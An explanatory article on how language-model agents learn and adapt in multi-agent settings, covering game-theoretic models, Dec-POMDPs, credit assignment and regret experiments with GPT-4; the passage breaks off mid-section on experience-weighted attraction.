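# How Language-Model Agents Learn and Adapt in Multi-Agent Systems

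## What it means for several agents to learn at once

A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop. The model reads text, writes a reply or calls a tool, reads the result, and continues until the task ends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) divides such an agent into the model and the harness, the ordinary code that assembles what the model reads, runs the tools and tracks the state of the task.

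Language-model agents often work in groups. For example, one agent may plan a piece of software while another writes it and a third tests it, or two agents may bargain on behalf of different owners. In multi-agent learning, the members of such a group change their behaviour in response to feedback from the task and from each other. Most of the difficulty comes from the feedback agents give each other, because it changes as each agent learns.

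A language model remembers nothing from one call to the next. Apart from what training put into it, it can use only its context: the text it can read at the moment it acts, including the history of the interaction so far. So an agent whose operator clears the context, keeps no notes and leaves the model untouched will begin its next task just as it began the last one, however badly the last one went. If a team of such agents makes the same mistake every day, learning did not cause the mistake. (It might have cured it.)

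Some kinds of feedback are far more informative than others. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, record three things after each attempt at a task: a reward between 0 and 1, whether the attempt succeeded, and text, such as how many tests a program passed. A reward of 0.4 shows that the attempt was middling, while an error message that names the broken function shows what to repair. In a group, an agent also receives messages from other agents and can often see their moves, such as a bid or an edited file, but these are harder to interpret. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that agents need not do what they announce, and a visible refusal may be greed, retaliation or a misunderstanding.

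### Where a lesson can sit

Suppose an agent finds out that a certain trading partner breaks its promises. There are three places to keep that lesson.

| Store | When the change takes effect | How long it lasts | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | On the next step | Until the harness clears or cuts the text | Anyone with the transcript |
| Notes and prompts | The next time the agent reads them | Until someone edits or deletes them | Anyone with access to the files |
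| Weights | After a round of training | Until later training overwrites it | Developers, mostly by testing behaviour |

The broken promise is already in the context, so the agent may act differently on its next turn. This is in-context learning, in which new text in the context changes the model's behaviour while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. It needs no training, but the model has to reprocess its whole context at every step, which *Memory in the Loop* (2026) likens to rent. The context also has a maximum length, so keeping old experience leaves less room for new experience.

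The harness can save notes that outlast the task, either by writing a line about the partner to a file or by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads first. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, treat prompts, memory, skill files and control code together as a state that the agent carries from task to task. Updating this state takes little compute and has an immediate effect. But a note affects the model only when it is back in the model's context. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes this its main criticism, arguing that the ability depends on an external object and that the underlying model has learned nothing.

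There is good reason to treat notes as a separate route when several agents are involved, although Mirtaheri and colleagues count only two routes, context and weights, and notes could be considered an indirect form of context. A person can read a note, correct it or copy it to another agent, and a single edit to a shared prompt changes every agent that reads it, for better or worse. Not all notes are readable, however. Van Duijn and colleagues describe systems that store memories as lists of numbers, which help a program find related material but can't be read as text.

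A weight update changes the model itself. A developer collects attempts, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring replies become more likely. GRPO, a common method, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. The change takes up no room in the context and remains after the context is gone. Chen and colleagues call retraining after every session prohibitively expensive and warn that training on a handful of recent interactions can weaken general abilities. Cheaper methods adjust only a small set of added weights, and some systems apply them between tasks while the agent is in use, so weight updates are not always slow.

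*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) treats the text around a model as its fast weights and the parameters as its slow weights. Its training method updates the parameters using only the numerical score. It updates the text using the attempt itself as well, including the reasoning, tool calls and errors, so one sentence can hold a lesson that would take many attempts to learn from scores alone.

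In-context learning and weight updates can run together. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) places in-context learning within a single episode (one game from start to finish) and weight updates across episodes. The slower weight updates then shape how the agent learns in context. For example, training may make an agent quicker to retaliate or forgive in response to what it reads.

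An agent normally can't see any of its partner's three stores. It sees only the partner's moves and messages, and has to guess from them whether the partner has changed and whether the change will last.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

A small game can introduce the rest of the vocabulary. Two agents, A and B, exchange data once a day for different owners. Each can cooperate, by preparing an accurate file, or defect, by sending junk. If both cooperate, each earns 3 points. If both defect, each earns 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma, or the repeated prisoner's dilemma when the same pair plays it round after round. Researchers also use other payoffs (Weis and colleagues use 2, 1, 0 and −1). The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, but some of the thresholds below depend on their exact values.

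The points are rewards, which are numbers an agent receives after acting. The usual aim is to make their total over time as large as possible. When a language model is trained on rewards, its weights are updated to make replies that scored well more likely. If a reward is only added to the context as text, the agent won't necessarily act to raise it.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each history an agent may have seen. Examples include "always defect" and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other agent's previous move. A language model with its weights and notes fixed is also a policy, although nobody could write the rule down.

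In the first match, both agents play tit-for-tat, but B defects by mistake in the first round. In the second match, B makes the same mistake, but both agents instead repeat their last move if it earned 3 or 5 points and switch if it earned 0 or 1. C stands for cooperate and D for defect, with A's move and points listed first.

| Round | Both copy: moves | Points | Both keep or switch: moves | Points |
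|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, D | 0, 5 |
| 2 | D, C | 5, 0 | D, D | 1, 1 |
| 3 | C, D | 0, 5 | C, C | 3, 3 |
| 4 | D, C | 5, 0 | C, C | 3, 3 |

How well a rule does depends on the partner's rule. Two copying agents never recover from the slip. Each keeps retaliating against the other, so they average 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. Two keep-or-switch agents do better and are cooperating again by round 3. But when a copying A meets a keep-or-switch B, the same slip leads to a three-round loop (B defects alone, both defect, A defects alone), and they average only 2 points each per round.

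These agents' moves changed because the history changed, while their policies stayed the same. In-context learning works the same way. While the weights and notes stay fixed, the model is a single policy covering every possible history, and learning is part of how that policy responds to the history. A weight update replaces the policy with another. An edit to the notes also replaces it under Chen and colleagues' definition, in which the weights and the harness together determine the policy.

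A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most, given what the others do. In a single round of this game the best response is always to defect, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Repetition changes the sum. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, and after each round there is a probability γ that another follows. Tit-for-tat looks back only one move, so A needs to compare just three plans, with these expected totals:

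- always cooperate: 3/(1 − γ)
- always defect: 5 + γ/(1 − γ)
- alternate, starting with a defection: 5/(1 − γ²)

With γ = 0.9, which makes the average game ten rounds long, the totals are 30, 14 and about 26.3. Cooperating is a best response when γ is at least 2/3. In shorter games, A does better by defecting in some rounds.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others, meaning that no agent would gain by changing its own policy alone. Two tit-for-tat players form an equilibrium when γ is at least 2/3. Two agents that always defect form one whatever γ is, since an agent that cooperated alone would earn 0 in that round and gain nothing later. If both agents know which round is the last, they defect in it because their choice can't affect any later round. Cooperating in the round before then can't lead to cooperation in the last, so they defect there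 too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

An equilibrium is a property of the whole group, while regret measures how much more one agent would have earned by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Real tasks also involve a changing world and private information. The partially observable stochastic game can represent both, and is the general formal model of several agents acting over time.

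### Why learning together is harder than learning alone

Suppose A starts out cooperating every time. B tries defecting, earns 5, and saves a note recommending it. Meanwhile, A learns from its zeros and begins to defect. B reads its note, defects again, and earns 1. The note was correct when B wrote it. This is non-stationarity, the problem that an agent's environment keeps changing because the other agents are also changing. Albrecht and colleagues explain that, from B's side, A's policy is part of the environment. B may have no best strategy that it can find once and keep, because the best response depends on what the others choose, as *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) stresses.

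Where A stores what it learns affects how hard this is for B. If A adapts only in context, its reactions still follow a fixed rule, which B can in principle learn over many games. For example, B might learn that if it defects now, A will turn hostile later. If training is also changing A's weights, the rule itself changes while B is learning it. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent's actions enter the histories from which the others learn. B can therefore influence what A learns, and doing so on purpose is called opponent shaping.

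Even if the agents do settle, the outcome may be poor. Mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat can both be equilibria of the repeated game, but each agent gets 1 point a round from the first and 3 from the second. Meulemans and colleagues cite "folk theorems", which show that most games that are at all complex have infinitely many Nash equilibria.

Agents usually start learning by exploring at random, which favours the worse outcome, mutual defection. Against a partner that picks its moves at random, cooperating earns 1.5 points on average and defecting earns 3, so two beginners will each collect evidence for defecting. Once both defect, neither gains by switching to cooperation alone. Albrecht and colleagues describe the same problem in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by cooperating but hunting alone is safer.

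The better outcome needs little trust. If γ is again 0.9 and an agent can choose only between tit-for-tat and always defecting, tit-for-tat has the higher expected total when the chance that the partner also plays it exceeds 1 in 17. But an agent that has met only random moves has never seen a partner whose cooperation depends on the agent's own. Talking might help the pair agree on the better equilibrium, if each has some reason to believe what the other says.

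The remaining difficulty is credit assignment, which means working out which agent and which step deserve the reward for a joint result. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of three robots that all try to collect an item. Two of them collect it together, while the third is too weak to contribute. All three receive a reward of +1, so a learning method that uses only rewards will reinforce the third robot's useless attempt too.

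The same thing can happen with A and B if a trainer sees only their combined score. A total of 56 points over ten rounds fits nine rounds of cooperation and one of mutual defection (54 + 2). It also fits six rounds of cooperation and four in which one agent defected alone (36 + 20), but the total does not show which agent defected. Separate scores would show that, but not which steps led to a result. In the copying match above, A's zero in round 3 resulted from B's slip in round 1 and A's own retaliation in round 2. For a software team, a failed test may come from a vague plan, a wrong line of code or a fault in the test itself, and the team score is 0 in every case.

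## Writing a team of agents as a reinforcement-learning problem

To state these difficulties exactly, researchers write the group as a partially observable stochastic game. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Agent Environment Cycle Games*, define the game as a tuple, or ordered list of parts, ⟨S, n, {Aᵢ}, P, {Rᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, {Oᵢ}⟩:

- S is the set of possible states. A state holds everything that affects what can happen next, whether or not any agent can see it.
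- n is the number of agents, and i stands for any one of them.
- Aᵢ is the set of actions open to agent i.
- P gives the probability of each next state s′, given the current state s and the actions of all the agents.
- Rᵢ gives agent i's reward, a single number that depends on s, all the actions and s′.
- Ωᵢ is the set of observations that agent i could receive.
- Oᵢ gives the probability of each of those observations, given agent i's own action and s′.

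At each step, all the agents choose their actions at once, the state changes, and each agent receives its own reward and observation. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the state only has to record the latest pair of moves so that each agent can observe what the other did. The reward function Rᵢ is the table of points. In other games, much more is hidden from the agents. For example, *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) treats each agent's capabilities as hidden from its peers, who learn about them only by interacting.

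Agent i chooses its actions with a policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ), where the history hᵢ lists its own past observations and actions. It tries to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the sum runs either forever or for a fixed number of steps H. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less, and it enters the sum the same way the chance of another round did in the prisoner's dilemma.

If all the agents receive the same reward, the game is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes its solution as a joint policy, made up of one policy for each agent, that has the highest expected total reward for the team. At least one best joint policy is always deterministic. A best joint policy is also a Nash equilibrium, because if one agent could gain by changing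 only its own policy, the team's reward would rise too, and the joint policy would not have been the best.

A team may have several best joint policies, and agents that have not learned together may follow different ones. In one game in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), the model Gemini 3 Pro considers whether switching on a light should mean "cat" or "dog". It notes that there is no inherent reason to prefer either, which makes signalling risky.

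Even with a full description of the game, finding a best joint policy is very hard. Over H steps, an agent with |Ω| possible observations can face (|Ω|^H − 1)/(|Ω| − 1) different observation histories, and a deterministic policy assigns an action to each. If two agents each have two actions and two possible observations, then over three steps each agent has 7 histories and 2⁷ = 128 policies, which makes 128² = 16,384 joint policies. With four agents, four actions, five observations and ten steps, the number of joint policies has about 5.9 million digits.

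Much of this difficulty arises because the agents observe different things. Amato explains that if agents can share all their observations instantly, without penalty and without errors, the team can be treated as a single agent that picks everyone's actions. Many language-model teams come close to meeting this condition because every member reads the same transcript.

### Two turns of a coding team

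*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) adapts the Dec-POMDP to language models. An observation is a prompt, and an action is a whole reply, including any message to another agent. The history has to fit into a context of at most C tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The paper divides the state into a part the system can access and a part only the user knows. The reward depends only on the accessible part.

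Suppose two agents, a writer and a tester, are asked to produce a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, or "None" if the list is empty. The function will be graded on ten hidden tests.

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State | The brief, an empty folder, the hidden tests and the user's unstated wishes | The same, but with code, three visible tests and their results in the folder |
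| Writer observes | The brief and an instruction to write code | An error: for the list 1, 2, 3, 4 the code returned 3 instead of 2.5 |
| Tester observes | The brief and an instruction to write tests | The writer's code |
| Writer's action | Code that sorts the list and returns one middle item | A fix that averages the two middle items when the length is even |
| Tester's action | Three tests, one of them with an even-length list | A fourth test, with an empty list |
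| What happens next | The harness runs the three tests and one fails | The harness runs the hidden tests and nine of ten pass |
| Shared reward | 0 | 0.9 |

The writer's second action depends on the brief, its first draft and the error message. The tester's work can affect this action only through what the writer has received. With γ = 1, the total reward is 0.9 rather than 1 because the code crashes on an empty list. The writer overlooked a line in the brief, and the tester thought of that case one turn too late for the writer to respond. Both agents receive 0.9, which doesn't identify either mistake. If the user also wanted the function to skip missing values but never said so, a team whose function didn't skip them could still have scored 1.

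### What counts as one action

In the table, an action is a whole reply, but it could also be a single token. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this token-level version for one model. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the same text with that token added. The reward is usually 0 until the reply ends.

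A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can write 10²⁵⁰⁰ different replies of 500 tokens. Treating each token as a separate action replaces one choice among 10²⁵⁰⁰ replies with 500 choices among 100,000 tokens. The policy stays the same, since the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. But a training method can then give different tokens different amounts of credit, and it has to propagate the reward back over many more steps.

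Discounting the reward at every token would make training favour short replies, even if they were no better. With γ = 0.99 per token, a reward of 0.9 at the end of a 500-token reply is worth about 0.006 at the start, compared with 0.33 for a 100-token reply. *MARFT* (Liao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), a framework for training teams of language models, shows that discounting within a reply can change which policy is best, and it discounts only between turns.

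An action can also be a whole subtask, such as "get the function working". Amato calls this a macro-action. It may take many replies and tool calls, so the agent makes far fewer decisions, and a developer can follow them more easily. However, agents finish their macro-actions at different times, so each agent has to account for how far along the others are. The reward for a finished subtask also doesn't show which reply made it succeed.

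*Reinforcement Learning-Augmented LLM Agents for Collaborative Decision Making and Performance Optimization* (Qiu, Xu and Yue, 2025) partly restricts what agents can do. They pick from a short list of steps such as "plan", "unit-test", "repair" and "finalize", and may repair code only after a failed check. This rules out many useless moves, but agents can still write any text within each step.

Subtasks are the natural unit of action for an orchestrator. *From Words to Actions* (2024) models a planner whose actions are subgoals for several other agents, and proves a bound on its regret. But the bound holds for an idealised "perfect setting", and the planner acts as a central controller. *History Matters* (2026) treats delegation as the action to be learned, and notes that earlier training methods fix in advance which agents take part and how to combine their work.

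### Whether these teams are multi-agent systems at all

La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that much of the research on groups of language-model agents takes the name "multi-agent systems" from an older field without adopting its substance. That field dates back to the 1980s and studies agents that pursue their own goals, interact with one another, and share an environment that doesn't depend on how any of them works internally.

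La Malfa and colleagues find four things missing from many language-model teams. First, the models learn alone, by answering users, so cooperation has to come from a script or an orchestrator. Second, the environment is mostly text, designed around what language models can read. Third, the agents usually run in a fixed sequence or in parallel batches, whereas independent agents would start and stop at their own times. In a literature of more than 1,400 articles, they identified 22 that explicitly model or discuss asynchronous agents. Fourth, papers report "emergent" group behaviour without measuring it. Of more than 60 papers that mention such behaviour, only a few define a clear metric for it.

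Writing a team as a Dec-POMDP does not answer this criticism, because the definition requires separate policies and observations but not autonomy or social ability. A script that always passes code from a writer to a tester satisfies it. The criticism is strongest when all the agents read one transcript and one developer controls their prompts, weights and reward. The problem is then close to a single-agent one, and having several agents is mainly a way to organise the computation. The criticism is weaker when agents have private information or work for different owners.

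La Malfa and colleagues also present the opposing views that orchestrators and fixed workflows are enough to coordinate complex teams, and that most practical tasks don't need an open environment. Proponents of both views accept the description but deny that it is a problem. Part of the description is out of date. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 system to run up to 100 sub-agents. Anthropic has had sixteen copies of Claude build a C compiler in parallel, although it doesn't say in its public account whether it trained them to coordinate.

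In the formal game, the transition function P can be deterministic even when the agents' policies are random. La Malfa and colleagues argue that language models' randomness undermines papers that assume a deterministic environment, but this objection confuses the policies with the environment. The randomness does matter for safety, as they say, because an agent may not respond to a safeguard in the same way every time.

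### Mismatches that a change of notation can repair

The model already covers adaptation within a game, since a fixed policy can respond to the game's history. *SOM* (2026), a method for modelling opponents, includes past rewards in that history and draws the opponents' policies from a set of fixed, rule-based and adaptive strategies. The model also covers notes that an agent keeps from task to task, if the whole series of tasks counts as one long game, with the notes as part of the state and each edit as an action. This formulation doesn't describe how an agent adapts, so researchers also fit learning rules to observed behaviour.

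Agents in real teams rarely act at the same moment. Terry and colleagues prove that any game with turns can be rewritten as one with simultaneous moves, and vice versa. A turn-based game becomes simultaneous if the state records whose turn it is and only that agent's action has an effect. To convert a simultaneous game into a turn-based one, the agents choose their actions one at a time, without seeing each other's choices, and the environment then carries them all out together. *Dr. MAS* (2026) handles turns by labeling each step with the active agent.

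The order in which agents' actions are processed can still cause bugs. In Cleanup, a popular test environment, agents fire beams to clean a river. Terry and colleagues found a bug that had gone unnoticed for years: one version of the software always processed the first agent's beam first, so swapping two agents' labels could change how much of the river they cleaned. Two coding agents that edit the same file could have a similar problem if the harness keeps whichever version arrives last.

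Liao and colleagues propose the Flexible Markov Game, which adds a dependency function D for teams in which one agent needs another's output. In the coding team, setting D to 1 from the writer to the tester means the tester reads the new code before acting. An orchestrator can change D from step to step, and if D is always 0, the agents act independently. D describes a workflow compactly, but the original game can already express the same workflow by splitting each turn in two and adding the writer's code to the tester's observation. The new tuple also omits observations and lets agents use the global state, so modeling a team with private files would require restoring Ωᵢ and Oᵢ.

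An orchestrator may also create agents in the middle of a task. Zhang lets the set of agents change over time and adds actions that remove an agent or create one with a given role and context. Each run produces an orchestration trace, a graph of events such as new agents, messages, tool calls, returned results and the steps that combine them. The expected future reward depends on the trace so far, which can grow, whereas the older model uses a state of fixed form. If the set of agents never changes, the trace reduces to an ordinary Dec-POMDP history.

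Zhang uses the trace to organise a survey of the field, distinguishing eight families of reward and eight units that can carry credit or another training signal, from a single token to the whole team. The survey also lists five decisions an orchestrator can learn: when to create an agent, which agent to give work to, how to communicate, how to combine results and when to stop. Only two of the 84 works Zhang included attach a signal to individual messages, and Zhang found no method that explicitly uses reinforcement learning to train the decision to stop.

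Zhang presents all this as bookkeeping and claims no new guarantees. That seems right, because as long as the number of agents is limited, the original game can handle new ones by including every possible agent from the start and leaving most of them idle. This would be clumsy but valid for Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot says can run 300 sub-agents.

To include feedback in words, developers only have to decide where it goes in the game. For example, an error message can be part of an observation while the reward stays a number. Yang and colleagues describe how developers get that number from a model trained on people's preferences, from a rule such as passing a unit test, or from a language model acting as a judge. The game has the same form under all of these choices.

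### Mismatches that break the guarantees

A reward that changes during training is a more serious problem, because Rᵢ has to be a fixed function. Qiu and colleagues combine scores for quality, speed, coordination and compliance with rules. They rescale each score within its batch of attempts and give coordination more weight early in training than later, so the same attempt can earn different rewards at different times. Strictly, their team is a series of slightly different Dec-POMDPs rather than the single one they describe, and a proof about any one of them does not cover all of training.

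The theory also lets a policy use the agent's whole history, whereas a harness may cut or summarise old text to fit the context. If the tester in the example lost the brief after turn 1, it could not know what the code should return for an empty list. Amato warns that policies based only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history. A shortened context discards less of the history than that, but an agent with one may still be unable to follow the policy that is best in theory.

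Many guarantees require the agent to have tried enough alternatives. For example, Q-learning estimates the value of each action and converges for a single agent in a fully observable environment if the agent explores properly and its updates gradually shrink. With 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible replies, an agent can try only a tiny fraction of them, and few long histories will ever occur twice.

Zhang shows why this matters when an orchestrator decides whether to create a helper. Suppose it adds a tester only to hard tasks, where the tester raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, and leaves out the tester on easy tasks, where the rate is 80%. In its records, the success rate is 60% with a tester and 80% without, so the tester looks harmful. To find the true effect, the orchestrator has to try both choices from the same point, or the researcher has to make assumptions about the choice the orchestrator didn't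 take.

Single-agent results also assume a fixed environment. They no longer apply when the writer and the tester are trained together, because the tester is part of the writer's environment and changes during training. Proving convergence then requires separate theorems about several learners.

One way to limit the problem is to update one agent at a time. Liao and colleagues build on an identity that divides a team's gain among its members in order. If the expected reward is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after the writer's action and 0.8 after the tester's, the writer contributes 0.2 of the gain and the tester 0.1. The identity always holds, and under further assumptions it supports proofs that each small update will improve the team. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee does not extend to the training method they use in practice, which learns from limited samples.

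Shared weights break the assumption that each agent has its own policy. Suppose exactly one of two agents must claim a job, and both have the same weights and read the same prompt. Each independently claims the job with the same probability p, so exactly one of them claims it with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/2. With separate policies, one agent can always claim the job and the other can always leave it, so they succeed every time. The result that some best joint policy needs no randomness therefore does not hold for agents with shared weights and identical prompts.

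Different role prompts can solve this by letting one set of weights produce two behaviours, but they don't separate the updates. Training that improves the writer also changes the tester, so a proof that assumes one agent improves while the others stay fixed no longer applies. Training also can't change one agent alone to test for a Nash equilibrium. Sharing weights can still work well. Liao and colleagues compared shared and separate weights in 24 combinations of team size and benchmark, with one trained model for each arrangement. Shared weights scored higher in 13 and separate weights in 10, with one tie.

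## How agents adjust to each other during a game

During a game, an agent with fixed weights and no notes can adjust only through its context. The harness adds the result of each round to that context.

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), the prompt contains the rules and a list of all the rounds so far, with both players' choices and the outcome of each. It ends with a request to consider the opponent's strategy and name one move. Every round is a separate call, so in round 50 the model has to work out again from the list whatever it worked out about its opponent in round 49. The model also has to process a longer list each round. Over a game of 300 rounds, the harness sends 44,850 entries in all (0 + 1 + … + 299), which is one reason some researchers shorten or summarise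 the history.

### Regret in three rounds

To judge how well an agent adjusts, researchers often measure its regret against the best single action in hindsight:

Regret = maxₐ Σ rₜ(a) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

Here rₜ(a) is what action a would have earned in round t against the opponent's actual move, aₜ is the action the agent took, and both sums run over all rounds. Suppose a win earns 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, as in Wang and colleagues' game.

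| Round | Opponent | Agent | Agent earns | Always rock | Always paper | Always scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Scissors | −1 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | Rock | Paper | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | Scissors | Paper | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1 | 3 | 5 | −2 |

Always playing paper would have earned 5 and the agent earned 1, so its regret is 4. Regret can also be negative: an agent that played paper, paper and rock would have earned 9, which is 4 more than the best fixed action. A stricter measure, dynamic regret, compares the agent with the best action in each round. Those actions earn 9 in total, so the agent in the table has a dynamic regret of 8.

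A "no-regret" agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds (sublinearly), whatever the opponent does, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If all the players learn this way, their average play approaches a kind of equilibrium.

The regret calculation holds the opponent's moves fixed, which matters a great deal in some games. If two agents cooperate for ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each earns 30 points. Defecting against those ten cooperative moves would have earned 50, so each agent has a regret of 20, even though its partner would probably have retaliated. Low regret shows that an agent responded well to the moves the others made, but not that it influenced those moves well or that the group did well.

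### Where GPT-4 kept its regret low and where it failed

In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the regret of GPT-4 and several other models of that period. After each round, the prompt listed the loss for every action, including those the model had not chosen. The model then gave a probability for each action in the next round. In the prompt, the researchers asked the model to use the history but did not explain how or mention regret.

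No finite experiment can prove how regret grows in the long run, so Park and colleagues used two statistical tests. One checks whether the average regret per round falls more often than it rises. The other models total regret as a power of the number of rounds and checks whether the fitted exponent is below 1.

The models passed the test in most settings, including some with random losses and others where losses followed a straight line or a wave. GPT-4 sometimes had lower regret than two standard no-regret algorithms. GPT-4o passed in games of 500 rounds with random losses, but it learned considerably more slowly than one of these algorithms. Its regret grew with an exponent of 0.85, compared with 0.60 for the algorithm, so doubling the length of the game would multiply the model's regret by about 1.8 and the algorithm's by about 1.5.

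Park and colleagues also had models play each other in six types of two-player game and in 100 randomly generated games with three or four players. The models saw only what each of their own actions would have earned in earlier rounds, never the payoff table. Their regret was again sublinear in most cases.

Some opponents are much harder because they can trap a simple learning rule. "Follow-the-leader", for example, picks the action with the lowest total loss so far. Suppose two actions have losses of 5 and 0 in round 1, 0 and 10 in round 2, 10 and 0 in round 3, and continue to alternate between the last two pairs. The second action has the lower total after round 1, so the rule picks it and loses 10 in round 2. The first action then has the lower total, so the rule switches to it and loses 10 in round 3. The rule loses 10 in every round after the first, while sticking with either action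 would lose 10 only every other round. GPT-4 avoided this trap by recognising the alternation and predicting the next loss.

GPT-4 did worse when the pattern was less obvious. In one sequence, the two actions still alternated as the bad one, but the bad action's loss varied randomly between 9 and 10, and the good action's loss changed over time. In another, the experimenters saw GPT-4's probabilities first, then assigned a loss of 10 to the action it favoured and 0 to the other. An agent that commits fully to one action each round always loses 10 in this second sequence. The better of the two fixed actions loses at most 5 a round on average, so the agent's regret grows by an average of at least 5 a round. On both sequences, the tests gave no evidence that the regret of GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo was sublinear.

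When GPT-4 explained its choices, it tended to add up or average past results and then include some randomness, as many no-regret algorithms do. Park and colleagues prove that a model could acquire this behaviour by learning to predict the choices of people who act on incomplete information. They call this explanation hypothetical because the companies have not published how they trained these models.

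### Predicting a move and acting on the prediction

A model can also recognise a pattern and fail to use it. Akata, Schulz and colleagues had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play 144 types of two-player game in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (preprint 2023, journal article 2025). Each player had two options, each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt included the payoffs and the history of play. GPT-4 generally did best. All three models did well when self-interest was enough and poorly when they had to coordinate.

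In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 played against a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the defection. This looks unforgiving, but it was profitable because this partner would never retaliate. When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round 3.

In the Battle of the Sexes, two players earn points only if they choose the same option, and each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a partner that alternated between the options, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, which cost it points. When they asked it to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation from round 5 as a player and from round 3 as an outside observer. When they asked it to predict first and then choose, it began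 to alternate in round 6.

The answer format probably contributed to the failure. The experimenters let GPT-4 reply with only one token, so it could not write down a prediction before choosing. Asking for a prediction first put it in the context, where the choice could depend on it. Later reasoning models write intermediate steps without being asked.

### How the recorded history changes play

How a harness records past rounds can affect agents' behavior as much as what happened in those rounds. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025) tested this with 18 copies of GPT-4o choosing routes through a road network for 40 rounds. The first network has two routes, and each driver loses 210 points plus 10 for every driver on the chosen route. In equilibrium, nine drivers take each route and everyone loses 300 points.

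The second network adds a free link between the two routes. Taking the link is each driver's best choice whatever the others do, but when all 18 take it, each pays 360. This is Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes every driver worse off.

Goodyear and colleagues recorded the game's history in eight ways by combining three choices. Agents read either the full transcript, including their own earlier replies, or a summary of the results. The history covered either everyone's moves or only the agent's own, and it gave either the agent's payoff in each round or its regret, which is how much more it would have earned on the best route.

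Regret may be more helpful than payoff because an agent that reads its payoff has to work out for itself whether switching would have helped. For example, if 17 drivers choose the same route out of two, each pays 380 from a budget of 400 and keeps 20. A driver who had switched to the other route would have paid 230 and kept 170. The driver's payoff is therefore 20, and the regret is 150.

With full transcripts, the agents behaved like a herd. In the first network, the less crowded route carried only about 15% of the drivers on average, compared with about 40% when the agents read summaries. Identical models that read about the same traffic jam tend to leave it at the same time and cause another on the other route. In the second network, the format changed how many of the 18 agents found the link:

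| What the agents read | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs and everyone's moves | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs and own moves | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret and everyone's moves | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret and own moves | 17.5 | 17.7 |

For comparison, in an earlier experiment with human drivers, an average of 14.8 out of 18 took the link. An agent on the link always sees a regret of 0, so the regret format nearly reveals which route is best for that agent. But the agents that learned best ended up paying about 360 each, when they could have paid 300 if they had all ignored the link.

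Summaries helped here but hurt in one of Park and colleagues' experiments, where the losses alternated for a while and then one action became permanently worse. GPT-4 did very well with the raw history and much worse when given only each action's total loss. The two findings are compatible because the summaries left out different things. The totals removed the order of events, which the model needed to recognise the pattern. Goodyear and colleagues kept every round in order and removed the agent's own earlier reasoning, which was often wrong or concerned only with the previous round.

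### Three learning rules, updated by hand

These experiments show whether agents adjust well, but not how they do it. One way to find out is to write down possible learning rules and see which best predicts the agents' moves.

The simplest is value learning. The agent keeps a value V(a) for each action and, after each round, moves the value of the action it took towards the reward r:

V(a) ← V(a) + η[r − V(a)]

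The learning rate η, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the step. This rule ignores the opponent entirely.

In fictitious play, the agent instead estimates the probability P(b) that the opponent will play each move b:

P(b) ← P(b) + η[I(b) − P(b)]

I(b) is 1 if the opponent has just played b and 0 otherwise. The agent then calculates what each of its actions would earn on average against these probabilities, and favours the best one.

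Experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which the economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho introduced in 1999, combines the two. Each action has a score, A(a), called its attraction, and N measures how much experience the agent has built up:

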